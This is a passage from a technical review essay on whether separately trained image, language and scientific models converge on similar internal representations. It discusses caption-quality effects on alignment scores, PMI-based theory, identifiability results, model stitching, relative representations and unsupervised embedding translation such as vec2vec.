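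The levelling-off also doesn't rule out missing information altogether. After the first 250 words, Gemini may have added little of what DINOv2 encodes, such as the exact position of a dog's legs. But the test makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to short captions.

The original captions did have a problem, which was that language models represented them less similarly. Pairs of language models had RSA scores of 0.92–0.99 with Gemini's captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia images, but two language models from different families scored only 0.75 with the original captions. An image model's representations are unlikely to match those of either language model when the two language models differ from each other.

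### Do newer language models still follow the trend?

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that language models have become more aligned with image models since 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models. They fitted lines to the models from the original study and used those lines to predict the alignment of newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in that study, on at least one benchmark.

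The predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The old trend kept some predictive value when ability was measured by HellaSwag (R² of 0.30) or by predicting Wikipedia text (0.49). On four benchmarks of science, maths, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models were much better at these tasks, but their alignment with DINOv2 had stopped rising. Leaving out models with instruction tuning or reasoning training didn't restore the trend, and neither did using larger versions of DINOv2.

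Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions had influenced the original result. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captioned images, and correlated each model's alignment with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used 1,024 pairs at a time and k = 10, as in the original study.

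| Captions | Type | Correlation of alignment with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| WIT (the original set) | Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, summarised to about 10% of its length | Short, based on detailed captions | 0.59 |
| DOCCI | Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |

The correlation for CC3M could easily be due to chance, but the one for DOCCI is unlikely to be, and it was just as high after calibration. The DOCCI correlation also remained strong when a language model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so Herbst and colleagues argue that the trend depends on captions being clean and visually informative rather than long. With only 21 models, the differences between the rows are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible given how poorly even the language models handled the Wikipedia captions.

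Herbst and colleagues present this as evidence that the trend persists for newer models, but it does not necessarily contradict Koepke and colleagues, who asked whether the trend continues beyond the models that established it. A correlation across 21 models, from the old BLOOMZ family to recent ones such as Qwen3, can be strong because the weak models are poorly aligned, even if the best ones have all reached the same level. Settling the matter would require repeating Koepke and colleagues' extrapolation on DOCCI. The DOCCI result also doesn't test alignment in fine detail, since it too uses neighbourhoods of 1%, where Koepke and colleagues agree that better language models are more aligned.

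Alignment also tracks some abilities more closely than others. On DOCCI, it had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Huh and colleagues had found that alignment rose with GSM8K scores too, perhaps because in 2024 the models that were good at maths also knew the most about the world. Recent models get much of their mathematical skill from specialised training, and there is no obvious reason for that training to change how they represent a photograph's caption.

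A small text model can also align with image models better than much more capable language models do. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. On the original 1,024 pairs, its mutual kNN score with DINOv2 was 0.184. The highest-scoring language model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with about 660 times as many parameters. The encoder was trained only on text, but an image-captioning model had written two of the three descriptions of each image, so the encoder learned about vision indirectly. Even so, a model can become more aligned with image models without becoming better at language tasks in general, which weakens the hypothesis's claim that models converge as they improve.

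### How close is close?

On the Wikipedia pairs, the best score Herbst and colleagues found between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143. Pairs of image and language models scored above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, another set of photographs with captions written by people. Two image models or two language models scored about 0.5. With good captions, the cross-modal score is therefore more than half the score within a modality, so the gap is much smaller than it appeared from the original score of 0.16.

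Surprisingly, these pairs also scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text encoders learn together from matched images and text. CLIP's training rewards it for placing an image near its own caption, while mutual kNN checks whether the image and the caption have the same neighbours. A model can do the first well and the second only moderately, so the higher scores don't mean that separately trained models are better at connecting images with text. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, did both well and scored highest.

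The agreement between image and language models occupies a small part of each representation. It is strongest in later layers, but never in the last one, where a language model prepares to predict the next word. When Herbst and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation, about 100 preserved most of the alignment, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. Koepke and colleagues' RSA score peaked at three directions, but the two findings are compatible because a few directions can distinguish pictures of animals from pictures of vehicles, which determines the order of most pairs, while identifying the closest 1% requires more directions.

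The four groups disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Huh, Gröger, Koepke, Herbst and their colleagues all find that image and language models agree far more than chance would produce. Those who also compared models of the same modality find that image-language pairs agree less than same-modality pairs. With 1,024 inputs and neighbourhoods of ten, all four groups find that weak language models are less aligned with image models than stronger ones are. They disagree about whether alignment is still rising among the best models and about what counts as convergence. Koepke and colleagues require agreement on fine detail, which the evidence doesn't show. Gröger and colleagues accept a rising share of common neighbours, and there is evidence for that, at least for coarse neighbourhoods. The stricter standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of "a shared statistical model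 of reality".

Isola appears to have moved some way towards the critics. He co-authored *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which cites both critiques, calls the extent of convergence unclear and describes the agreement across modalities as mostly coarse.

### Matching images and captions without examples

Schnaus and colleagues tested whether this coarse agreement is enough to match images with captions. They gave a program a set of image representations and a set of caption representations, without indicating which belonged together. The program grouped each set into 30 clusters, looked for the pairing of clusters that made the two arrangements most alike, and then refined a rotation from one space to the other. This method can work only if image and language models have something in common.

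On COCO, it worked approximately. After the rotation, an average of 15% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true match was, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP. The rotation also sorted CIFAR-10 images into their ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. These results are about what one would expect if the models' representations shared a broad layout but differed in the details. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a rotation on some class names and found that it also carried directions for other classes from a language model into image classifiers trained without text. In the classifiers, these directions raised the score of the correct class.

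In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried matching without examples on five datasets, and it worked only on COCO. It failed on environmental sounds, chest X-rays, CT scans and Flickr30k, a set of captioned everyday photographs much like COCO. On CT scans, all 56 combinations of image and text models scored close to chance.

The models shared some structure even where matching failed. Using scans paired with their reports, Sun and colleagues found a direction in the image model and a direction in the text model with a correlation of 0.87. But the shared directions accounted for only 0.5–10.5% of the variation in the CT representations, so the distances between scans mostly reflected variation that the reports didn't capture. To check that this caused the failures, Sun and colleagues stretched the shared directions eightfold, which left the correlations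 essentially unchanged. Once they had also corrected some mirrored axes, matching worked on all four datasets where it had failed. When they shrank the shared directions on COCO to a quarter of their original size, matching failed there too.

So two models can encode much of the same information and still arrange their inputs differently, because most of each model's representation space holds other information. Such models would get a low similarity score. Yet Sun and colleagues used 200 matched scans and reports to fit a linear map from the image model to the text model, and it identified medical findings slightly better than CT-CLIP, which others had trained on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients.

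## Why would separately trained models converge?

Nobody trained DINOv2 to match the representations of a language model, so even a partial match needs explaining. Huh and colleagues argue that training leaves few ways for a capable model to represent the world, and they sketch mathematically what representation such models would converge to. A more mundane explanation is that engineers train similar designs on similar data.

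### Tasks, size and simplicity

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence, one of which is the number of tasks a model must do. Every training example and every goal rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a model that must do many things well. A network that only has to tell cats from cars could rely on fur, wheels or the colour of the background. If it must also name the breed, count the legs and describe the weather, most shortcuts stop working. Predicting the next word in varied text amounts to many tasks at once.

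Larger model size also favors convergence. If some representation is best for a given training goal, a small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may learn different approximations of it. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to learn the best representation, and therefore the same one.

But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make models diverge. The remaining pressure, a bias towards simplicity, is supposed to prevent this. Engineers often penalise large weights, but networks tend towards simple solutions even without such penalties. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias gets stronger as networks grow. Much of the argument relies on that suggestion, which is hard to test, partly because what counts as simple depends on the network's design.

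The account applies only to models that do many things. Huh and colleagues don't expect a system that predicts protein structures to converge with one that keeps a car in its lane. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) add in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the three pressures explain why similarity might increase, but not why an image model and a text model should have anything in common in the first place. The mathematical argument addresses this question.

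### How co-occurrence could fix the arrangement

The argument is based on an imaginary world made of separate events, such as a cat or a car appearing. A camera turns each event into exactly one photograph, and a writer turns it into exactly one word. Both mappings are one-to-one, so no two events share a photograph or a word.

Suppose there are four events, and someone records 32 pairs that occurred close together in time:

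| | cat | sofa | car | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sofa | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| road | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

(A cat paired with a cat means that a cat was there at two nearby moments.) Each event accounts for a quarter of the total, so if events occurred independently, every cell would contain 32 × ¼ × ¼ = 2. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the real frequency with this expectation:

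PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The PMI is log₂(4/2) = 1 for the cat with itself, 0 for the cat and the sofa, and −1 for the cat and the car.

Now take a contrastive learner, a model that receives two observations and judges whether they occurred close together or were picked independently. It gives each observation a vector, f, and uses the inner product of the two vectors as its score. The best possible score is the logarithm of how much likelier the pair is in the first case than in the second, which is the PMI, give or take a constant. A perfectly trained learner therefore has:

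f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

With c = 1, the cat's vector has an inner product of 2 with itself, 1 with the sofa's, and 0 with the others. Four vectors of equal length satisfy this if the cat and the sofa are 60 degrees apart, the car and the road are 60 degrees apart, and the two pairs are at right angles.

Such vectors don't always exist. If the 4s and 2s in the table changed places, the cat's inner product with the sofa would have to exceed its inner product with itself, which is impossible for vectors of equal length. Huh and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming the world is smooth enough.

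Counting which photographs occur near each other gives the same table as counting which words do, except for the row labels. A learner trained only on photographs and one trained only on words would therefore have the same kernel, apart from a constant, and their representations would have the same shape.

Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. They arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in CIFAR-10 images, and the layout resembled both how language models represent colours and how people perceive them. The result is encouraging, but colours are an unusually favourable case because they correspond to words more neatly than most things do.

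The argument fails when the mapping isn't one-to-one. Suppose the writer uses "traffic" for both the car and the road. The cat and the sofa keep their PMI of 0 with each other, and both have a PMI of −1 with "traffic". But the text model has a single point where the image model has two points 60 degrees apart, and training on this text cannot separate them. Both models still represent the broad division between indoor and outdoor things, but they differ in the detail. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image and language models.

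Selective reporting causes a different problem, even when each event has its own word. Suppose the writer often leaves out the sofa when there is a cat on it, which cuts the count for cat and sofa from 2 to 1. Their PMI falls from 0 to −0.71, close to the −0.90 that the cat now has with the car. In the text model, the cat would be almost as unrelated to the sofa as to the car.

Huh and colleagues accept that their proof needs the one-to-one assumption. For real data, they suggest a weaker version in which two models align up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and by the models' capacity. This version is more believable but harder to refute, because any low score could reflect the cap unless someone measures the shared information separately. The original version predicts identical kernels, and therefore identical distances, but Gröger and colleagues found convergence only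 in neighbours, not in distances.

### Do the same outputs require the same representation?

Most language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of judging pairs, and a different body of theory covers them. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute probabilities in this way:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

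Here f(x) is the last layer's activation for input x, g(y) is a vector for the possible output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. By the theorem, if two such models have matching output probabilities for every input, then one model's last-layer activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

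The proof is short. Divide the probability of one output, A, by that of another, B, so that the sums cancel, and take logarithms. Because the models agree on the probabilities:

(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g*(A) − g*(B)) · f*(x)

The asterisks mark the second model. Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. If activations contain M numbers, M suitable pairs are enough to solve for f(x). The solution is f*(x) multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every input.

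The pairs are suitable only if their differences point in M independent directions in both models, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 should qualify because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in its last layer, but a classifier with 10 classes and 512 neurons wouldn't. The theorem also assumes that both last layers have the same width, and it doesn't cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found, as expected, that the last layers were closer to linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were.

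Even this doesn't guarantee high similarity scores. The toy model with a tripled car signal is a linear transformation of model A, but it arranges the three sentences differently.

A bigger limitation is that two real models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Ordinary training also tries to reduce the KL divergence between a model and its data.

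Two models can give nearly identical probabilities and still have very different internal representations. For example, two classifiers might both give "truck" a probability of 99.99% for the same picture, while one ranks "car" second and the other "horse". Their probabilities barely differ, but the first model represents trucks close to cars and the second close to horses. Nielsen and colleagues built a similar example for their proof. They shuffled the positions of a model's output vectors, moved the activations to match, and then lengthened the output vectors to make both the original and altered models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between their activations, after the best linear transformation, never exceeded 0.001.

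They also found a milder case in practice. Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The correlation was 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the two models' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and their activations had only two dimensions, which limited how many neighbours each class could have.

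Nielsen and colleagues restored the guarantee by using a stricter distance that also accounts for differences among unlikely outputs. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so with 768 neurons (M = 768), ε must be below about 0.00065. Their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the bound to apply, even with two-dimensional representations. A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), tested student networks trained to imitate a teacher. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities could lose concepts that a linear readout could recover from the teacher, but students trained to match its logits, the scores from which the probabilities are computed, kept more of them.

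These results weaken the argument from tasks. Good performance rules out some representations, but some very different ones have nearly the same training loss, so if models still converge, there must be another reason. Model size may be part of it. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by the stricter distance and had more similar representations.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue that a network can perform well while being badly organised inside. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved the original networks by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks of the same design in the ordinary way to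 draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in an evolved network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the mouth, whereas in a trained network it tended to distort the picture in ways that matched none of its parts.

Drawing one skull is a very narrow task, so this finding doesn't contradict the claim that training on many tasks leads to convergence. It is only a conjecture that large models have the same defect. But the finding does undermine the assumption that models which perform well and agree with one another must have neatly separated concepts, since their concepts might all be tangled in a similar way.

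### Shared data and shared design

If models agree mainly because they learned from the same text, models trained on different languages should agree much less. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. They gave nine of these models translations of the same sentences and compared all 36 pairs of models. On one standard set of translations, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. For individual words, it was 0.38, compared with 0.03 when shuffled. English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training data.

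The Goldfish models share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models that different groups had built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, also transferred facts between models. When the researchers replaced the German model's activation for one country with the English model's rotated activation for another, the second country's capital became more likely in 85% of cases. The rate was 98% with the German model's own activation for the second country and about 50% with random activations.

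This is strong evidence that models can agree without sharing any training text. The texts may still have similar content, since newspapers and encyclopaedias in different languages cover many of the same things. Translated sentences also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, and a comparison with shuffled pairs can't rule out these surface similarities as a cause of the alignment. But they can't be the whole explanation, because alignment rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

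The form of the language also mattered. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and differences in syntax predicted alignment better than model quality did. If the models were converging purely on the world that the sentences describe, grammar shouldn't make much difference.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested for convergence much further from human writing, comparing 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms in space. The representations of the two kinds still aligned, though less closely than those of models with the same type of input. Among materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's.

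Shared data may explain some of this trend. Edamadaka and colleagues measured accuracy on OMat24, a collection of materials on which the best model and many of the others had trained. Training on OMat24 should make a model both more accurate on it and more similar to other models trained on it. The trend also appeared within families of models, which suggests that shared data isn't the only cause, but the researchers found that training data has a large effect. Two models of different designs that had both trained on OMat24 were more alike than two models of the same design trained on different data.

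The pattern reversed for inputs unlike the training data. On OMol25, a collection of larger and more complex molecules, the materials models grouped by model design instead of by training data. Nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, and their representations contained almost the same limited information. On familiar materials, the weak models differed from one another. A high similarity score can therefore mean that models all fail to capture the same information. The result also depends on how similarity is measured, since the models agreed more overall on the unfamiliar molecules but less about close neighbours.

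*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that design limited convergence. A world model predicts what an environment will look like after an action. The researchers trained predictors of the same design on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or pushing an object, but gave them input from different image models. Over ten rounds of training, predictors using SigLIP or MAE generally became more similar to a reference predictor using DINOv2. All three image models are transformers. A predictor using ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed far from the reference.

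Poor performance may not explain the ResNet predictor's isolation. It was usually the weakest predictor, but in the maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors that used the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72–74%), which were closely aligned with the reference. Li and colleagues found broadly the same division with SigLIP or MAE as the reference. Their evidence for convergence is weaker, because similarity didn't increase steadily over up to 50 rounds of training.

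In astronomy, researchers can compare representations with physical quantities as well as with one another. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 families of models, most of them trained on everyday images or text. It used linear readouts to predict the redshift (a measure of distance), mass and star formation rate of 45,000 galaxies from images taken by the ground-based Subaru telescope and the James Webb Space Telescope. Larger models tended to predict these properties better, with rank correlations between size and accuracy of 0.59 and 0.51 for the two telescopes. Models that predicted better also had higher mutual kNN scores, but not higher CKA, which fits the narrower hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues. Shared galaxy data can't be the main reason for the convergence, because few of the models had trained on galaxies.

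However, similar neighbourhoods don't ensure that two representations encode a physical quantity in the same way. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models matching observations from different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, neighbourhoods agreed more than expected by chance at some layer. They also fitted a linear readout for redshift on one survey's images and applied it to the other's. The readout's R² averaged 0.50 within a survey. When transferred between Subaru and James Webb images, its R² was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43, which is much worse than guessing the average redshift every time.

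The test was demanding, because a constant shift between the two surveys' activations would ruin the predictions, and a small correction might have repaired some of them. But the same network processed both sets of images, so differences between models can't explain the failures. In an explanation vocabulary, then, a direction that stands for redshift in one representation may need refitting in another, even when the two have similar neighbourhoods. Duraphe and colleagues also found no tendency for larger models to be more aligned, once they accounted for other differences, such as width and design.

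In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 existing models into one, which outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. Adding models with more varied designs helped. Smith and Sourav interpret the models as noisy views of one common structure. They may be right, but the gain also shows that the models have not converged yet, since combining identical representations would add nothing.

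Together, the tests rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that models agree only because they read the same text. Shared data and design still account for much of their agreement, and no study removes everything the models have in common. All the models learned through gradual adjustments to their weights, and their designers tend to copy what works. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may have made models more alike.

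### Is it reality that they converge on?

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations from different sources share a structure but deny that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. They point out that two models may share an inaccurate structure, and that even an accurate one needn't be fundamental.

Ramidi and Scharp's best example is dragons. The English and Portuguese words for a dragon both lie close to the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of both. The words and pictures share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things seem to people. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. They propose the more modest explanation that things occur together in people's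 experience, and people then produce text and images that preserve those patterns.

This criticism is persuasive against the Platonic language, but less so against the mathematics. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be anything that links observations, with no further physical meaning, so a dragon could count as one. But then the "reality" on which models converge includes everything people like to write about and draw, which makes the two accounts fairly similar.

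Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that would remain even if all models converged completely. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a model is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. Does the state represent dogs and misrepresent some horses, or does it correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light"? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlations can't settle it, because both interpretations predict the same activity. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't help either, because that state may also respond to horses in poor light.

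They suggest that Gröger and colleagues' findings show the problem in practice, but those findings seem to concern a different issue. Chance similarity between wide layers fades as researchers add more inputs, whereas the ambiguity about the horse would remain even with unlimited photographs.

Following philosophers who tie what a state represents to its function, Landau and Keren argue that researchers should work out what a network's internal state represents by looking at how the rest of the network uses it. If later layers treat the state as a sign of a dog, and the network fails at its task when a horse activates that state, there is a reason to call the response to the horse a mistake. Similarity scores can't provide that reason, because they compare two networks' activations but not how each network uses them.

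## Can one model use another model's representations?

In model stitching, researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still does its job.

### How stitching works

1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights. Keep the sender's layers up to some point and the receiver's layers after some point.
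2. Put a small map between them. It is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the sender's activation by a matrix and adds a fixed offset.
3. Train only the map.
4. Run new inputs through the combined network and divide its accuracy by the receiver's normal accuracy.

The layers of toy models A and B differ by a 45-degree rotation. If the map rotates B's activations back by 45 degrees, A's later layers get exactly the numbers they would normally get. The third toy model, with the stronger car signal, can also be stitched perfectly into A, because the map can divide that signal by three. Its CKA with A was only 0.85, so stitching can work perfectly despite differences that lower CKA.

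The map between the models has to be simple, or it could do the receiving model's computation itself. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) checked for this by stitching trained networks to ones with random weights. Accuracy was mostly low, as expected if the map was not solving the task itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 by joining the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. They called the result a "Franken-CNN", according to *NinaXander* (2026). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revisited stitching in 2021 as a way to compare representations. They and another group found that networks trained for the same task under different conditions could be stitched with little loss of accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) write in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that these results suggested that all successful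 networks arrive at functionally similar representations.

Two versions of one model may not need a map between their representations. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of a language model to the upper layers of the same model after further training, and also did the reverse. Every combination produced fluent text. The two versions had started from the same weights, so their axes already matched, whereas separately trained models have no common starting point.

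### Anchors instead of a map

In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to avoid training a map between each pair of models. Both models process the same set of reference inputs, called anchors, and every other input is then described by its similarity to each anchor. This list is the input's relative representation. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, writes it as:

r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(a_k))]

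Here E(z) is the model's activation for input z, a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and sim is usually cosine similarity. If the anchors are the sentences about the cat on the sofa and the car in the drive, the sentence about the cat under the car has the relative representation (0.71, 0.71) in both models, although its activations are (1, 1) in A and (0, 1.41) in B. A classifier trained on the relative representations from A will work on those from B without further training.

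The similarity lists stay the same if a model's activations are rotated, but change if the activations are stretched in one direction. In the model with the stronger car signal, the same sentence becomes (0.32, 0.95). The later layers of an existing network also can't use these lists, since they learned to process ordinary activations. Results depend on the choice of anchors too. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) found that random anchors with cosine similarity gave unstable, poorly aligned results across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. It proposes learning the anchors, which makes the method less simple.

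### Translating without paired examples

Stitching and relative representations require inputs that both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings using a million from each model, with different texts for each.

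Each model has an input adapter and an output adapter, which are small networks, and all translations pass through a shared core:

translation from model 1 to model 2 = out₂(core(in₁(x)))

Four training goals replace the missing pairs:

- **Adversarial loss.** Separate networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to make them fail. Others do the same inside the core's space, so that both models' embeddings become indistinguishable there.
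- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that goes through the core and back out to its own model should be unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** An embedding translated to the other model and back should also be unchanged.
- **Preserved relations.** Two embeddings should have the same inner product before and after translation.

The adversarial loss ensures only that the translations look right as a group. A translator could swap all texts about cats with all texts about cars, swap them back on the return trip, and still do well on the first three goals. It would probably fail the fourth, because cats and cars relate differently to other topics. When Jha and colleagues dropped either the cycle consistency goal or the preserved relations goal for one pair of models, the share of translations that landed closest to the right embedding fell from 91% to zero.

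This share, the top-1 accuracy, was between 82% and 100% for all 20 translations among five text models. Six of those results prove little because the models involved were all built on the same base network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched 99–100% of the time without translation. The table omits these pairs.

| Texts | Candidates | vec2vec's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
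| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| As in training, but to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Training was also fragile. For a pair of related models, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed time, but for an unrelated pair only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and 81% with 50,000.

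Because vec2vec's adapters and core are flexible networks, its success doesn't by itself show that two embedding spaces are related in a simple way. Dar's mini-vec2vec provides better evidence, since it uses a single linear map that is close to a rotation. It first sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities among one model's clusters best match those among the other's. With the cluster centres as anchors, it computes relative representations and uses them to estimate which embeddings correspond. It then fits a rotation to these estimated matches, applies it, searches for better matches and fits again, up to 100 times. The clustering and matching are run 30 times from different starting points to limit the effect of a few bad pairings.

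On the same 20 translations, Dar reached 96–100% top-1 accuracy. A run used about 52,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. For one pair of models, runs often got stuck at a worse solution with about 90% accuracy. After Dar increased the number of clusters to 30, this happened only occasionally.

Even when top-1 accuracy is near 100%, the translations are inexact, and much of each embedding remains specific to its model. With each model's average embedding subtracted, the translations' cosine similarity to the right target was only 0.49–0.71, an angle of 45 to 61 degrees. That is close enough to pick out one text among 8,192, because unrelated embeddings in hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles.

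Jha and colleagues present their results as support for a "strong" platonic representation hypothesis, in which models trained with the same objective and type of data converge so closely that a translation between their representations can be learned without paired examples. The evidence is good for embedding models on ordinary English text, but these models are a favourable case because their training directly targets the distances between texts. Other researchers had much less success matching images with captions without paired examples.

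### Which language models fit together

Language models are harder to combine because errors build up as a text gets longer. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from the last layer of one language model to the output head of another. The output head is the final step, which turns an activation into a score for each token. In their main example, Qwen does all the processing and Llama supplies only the output head.

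Some combinations wrote coherent answers. Human raters gave the better combinations an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models. Success depended heavily on tokenizers, the rules by which models split text into tokens. Among 23 pairs of larger models, writing quality had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched when both models split the same text. Good pairs matched on at least 67% of tokens, and failed pairs on at most 24%. This makes sense because the last layer of a language model mainly encodes which token comes next. If one model treats "sofa" as a single token and the other splits it into "so" and "fa", they are predicting different tokens.

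The sending model's size also mattered, but the receiving model's did not. On 100 questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 69% through the output head of Llama3.2-1B, which scored 42% by itself. In the other direction, Llama scored 28% through Qwen's head, hardly better than guessing among four answers. An output head only decodes the result of the sending model's computation, so using a stronger model's head adds no reasoning.

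Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are compatible only in their last one or two layers, and that this is not evidence of shared reasoning. Maps between layers a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through scored 0%. But they read the results through the receiver's output head. If they skipped the receiver's remaining layers, a score of zero is unsurprising, because the head would also struggle with the receiver's own middle-layer activations. This makes the failure in the middle layers hard to interpret. The identifiability theorem would lead us to expect the success in the last layer.

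Easier tests give better results. Gorbett and Jana also trained classifiers on one model's embeddings and tested them on embeddings mapped from another model. Accuracy fell by less than six percentage points in all 16 comparisons. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted linear maps between the last layers of five language models and checked whether a text's mapped representation was closer to the other model's representation of the same text than to those of 31 other texts. It was 70–97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best map was between a transformer and Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, although the similarity of their nearest neighbours was among the lowest of the model pairs.

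The most important result for explanations is from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who used affine maps to transfer sparse autoencoder features between language models of different sizes. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, describe the result as showing that small and large models have largely compatible feature spaces. If these maps can transfer features, they may also be able to transfer the tools that explain them.

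### Right answers from abnormal activations

Two models can be stitched together without having the same representations. Suppose A's later layers output "yes" to the question "Is there a cat?" if the first neuron's activation is above 0.5. The sender has a single neuron, which detects only the word "slept". Its activations for the three sentences (cat on the sofa, car in the drive, cat under the car) are 1, 0 and 1, so the stitched model gives the right answer for all three even though the sender doesn't detect cats.

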